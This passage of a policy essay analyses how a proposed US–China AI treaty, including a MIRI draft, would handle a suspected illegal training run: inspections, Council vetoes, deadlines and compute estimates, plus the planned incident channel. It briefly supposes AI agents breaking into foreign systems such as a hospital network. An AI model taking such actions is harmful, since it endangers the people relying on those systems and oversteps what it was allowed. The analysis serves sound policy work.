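| Take protective action | B alone | No limit | How strong "credible evidence" has to be |

On the fifth day, A replies that the heat comes from ordinary servers and attaches a list of them. B doesn't believe the list and asks the Council for a challenge inspection. The Council decides by consensus, and A is a member, so A can block the inspection by voting no.

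B may also be able to get the cluster inspected because A declared it. Members accept continuous on-site verification at declared sites, so the technical body could replace the seals and the meter with inspectors. But any Council member, including one under suspicion, can veto the technical body's decisions. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP limits, the size of cluster that members must declare, and the scope of banned research without waiting for approval, but this power doesn't cover inspections.

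A can't veto a whistleblower's report. The MIRI draft obliges members to offer asylum to people who report violations, and to their families. If an engineer from the hall contacted B, B would have better evidence, but it still couldn't enter the building.

B could then take protective action alone, but except in an emergency it would first have to try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The treaty's own Council would review the action afterwards, but B could block any finding against itself.

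B can therefore ask a question and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centre, but it can't inspect the site without A's consent. This is a serious flaw, because an inspection would probably answer the question.

The procedure would work much better if the hall were in a third country. The United States and China could approve an inspection there as soon as they agreed, and the host country would have a day to admit the inspectors. MIRI expects the two powers to check each other mainly through their own intelligence services, and the technical body has to give both of them everything it learns. Each would judge the other's compliance for itself, as in the US–Russian nuclear treaties. But New START also gave each side a yearly number of inspections that didn't depend on a joint vote.

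### Who judges the answer?

Vetoes might be necessary to get both powers to join, because neither is likely to sign a treaty that lets other states send inspectors into its most sensitive data centres against its will. MIRI also argues that no AI agreement is viable without both countries, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly as the technology develops.

One objection is that a state under suspicion would be judging its own case. While the Council has only two members, barring A from the vote would leave B to decide alone. A larger Council could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused state no vote and requires a large majority to stop an inspection. But many members of an AI council would depend on the United States or China for chips, models or military protection, and few could assess the technical evidence themselves.

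Letting countries request inspections of declared sites without a Council vote would be easier. The MIRI draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If B could use ten of them this way, A couldn't block a visit to the hall, and B wouldn't have to accuse A of anything to request one. Each country would still decide for itself what the inspectors' findings meant. The Council could still vote on inspections of undeclared sites, where a state has more to fear from a visit based on a false suspicion.

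A could also obstruct a visit by rejecting the inspectors, because both countries must approve the team. To reduce this risk, the draft has the technical body keep lists of approved inspectors, but these lists would help only if A had to accept anyone on them.

### Examining a model without taking it

The inspectors could settle the dispute about the idle hall without seeing any code, by checking the seals, testing the meter, and following the power cables to the hall next door. They would need to know what the chips had computed only if they found that the chips had been running.

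At that point A would worry about leaks. The MIRI draft deals with them most fully in its rules for permitted training runs above 10²² FLOP. The state must disclose all the training code and data, but the technical body's staff see the data under supervision, and the system records who looked at what. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run before it starts, and they may not remove storage devices or data. These runs can use only methods from an approved list, so the code should contain few new ideas worth stealing. Inspectors can still remember what they read in the data, which could include medical records, trade secrets or classified documents.

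The draft is less clear about the models themselves. The technical body can ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. Article X requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. But Article XIII, on safety tests, bars any state from accessing a model it didn't train unless the owner agrees. MIRI doesn't explain which rule applies to a checkpoint, and negotiators would have to settle this before any developer handed over a checkpoint.

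Harack and colleagues would rely more on machines. They propose installing verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked, much like Baker and colleagues' proposed trusted cluster. A could send its code and logs there for a partial rerun, and B would learn only whether the run broke the rules. They think this could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

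Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both countries could one day evaluate a model and report only the result. They warn that this depends on favourable advances in AI. Both countries would also have to be sure that nobody had trained the evaluator to favour one side, and someone would have to verify that claim about a model too.

Human inspectors can start now and may notice something that nobody thought to program a device to look for. But in a military data centre, a government is more likely to accept a device that reveals only a single yes or no than a team of foreign engineers. The MIRI draft lets the technical body use more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Country A could exploit this exception by calling the hall sensitive, so the two countries should agree on a list of sensitive sites before any dispute arises.

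### How short does the deadline have to be?

The MIRI draft includes estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimates assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed, using low-precision arithmetic. In the best case for B, A uses all five days to answer, the Council approves an inspection at once, and A opens the hall a day later. The last column shows how much computing A could do in those six days.

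| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned-size runs possible in six days |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 51 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 5 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | About half of one |
| 100 | 117 days | About a twentieth of one |

Even if A started its run only when B's question arrived, it could finish before it had to acknowledge the question. The trained model would also be easy to hide. For example, training a model with 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 180 gigabytes and fits on a small portable drive. The draft allows officials to search people and vehicles leaving a site before an inspection, but A could send the model over the internet.

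The chips are much harder to move than the model, because 10,000 of them fill about 1,250 servers. An inspection within a week would probably still find the cluster, and perhaps signs that someone had used it, even if the model was gone.

A very short deadline would also cause problems for an honest government, which may have to get records from a private company, check them for military secrets and translate them. If it has only a day to do this, it is more likely to make mistakes that look like lies. Such mistakes are especially dangerous under a treaty that allows military strikes. MIRI chose deadlines of hours and days in the hope that states would wait for the Council's ruling before taking protective action, but a state has little reason to wait for a ruling that has no deadline.

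The treaty could ease this problem by setting separate deadlines for stopping the suspicious activity and for explaining it. If A's chips are off, as it says, it would lose nothing by disconnecting the idle hall from the power supply within 24 hours, in view of a camera that B trusts. This would also test A's explanation. If the heat continued, its source must be elsewhere in the building. If it stopped, that would suggest the heat came from the hall, contrary to A's claim. A could then have two weeks to produce its records.

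A pause would cost more at a cluster that was doing declared work. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 10,000 chips for five days would waste $2.4 million of computing. That is affordable if it happens rarely, but B could use repeated questions to slow A's research. The treaty might limit the number of pauses each country can demand in a year, or make the country that demanded a pause pay for it if its suspicion was wrong.

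The right deadline also depends on what the agreement bans. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need almost four months to reach it, and one of 100,000 would need about 12 days. A five-day deadline for answers would then often leave time to stop the run before it reached the limit.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of this. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. The two leaders did agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, according to an AFP report published by Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

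ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions a right to ask questions or a deadline for answering them.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China channel on AI was still being set up. According to Report's summary of his speech, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), each country would use it to notify the other quickly of serious incidents involving its own models. The two governments also intended to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the channel again at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries on November 18 and 19.

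As Bessent described it, the channel relies on the country responsible for an incident to speak first. This is useful when that country knows what happened and wants to prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't help a country that has discovered an intrusion and wants to know who was behind it.

The two governments also had basic details to settle. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The countries would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to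 run the channel.

Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more notifications, but it would also catch an intrusion before anyone was hurt. California's normal 15-day deadline for incident reports would be far too long for either kind of incident.

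Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, raises the case of AI agents from one country accessing sensitive infrastructure in another. He thinks it is unclear how the responsible country could assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A small clarification procedure could help. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, for instance, China could ask which model and company were involved, whether the US government had ordered the operation, and whether the company had stopped the agents. The hospital's logs would show whether the intrusion had ended, and the company's logs might show that it began in a test. Both governments would want a quick answer, because mistaking an accident for an attack could start a conflict.

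A broader agreement seems unlikely soon. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

MIRI also expects governments to move in stages. In the draft's example, the two countries set up secure channels, exchange confidential information once a year about their most important AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. Later, but before a full agreement takes effect, they test ways to verify how chips are used. MIRI recommends funding pilot projects that use satellite data or public sources.

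The dispute about the idle hall would make a good pilot. Each country could volunteer a small commercial data centre and secretly switch on some of its chips on a few nights. The other would use satellite images and power data to try to work out which nights, then send questions and visit the site. Neither would have to reveal a model or any code. The countries would learn how often they missed real activity, how often they raised a false alarm, and how many days it took to get a useful answer.
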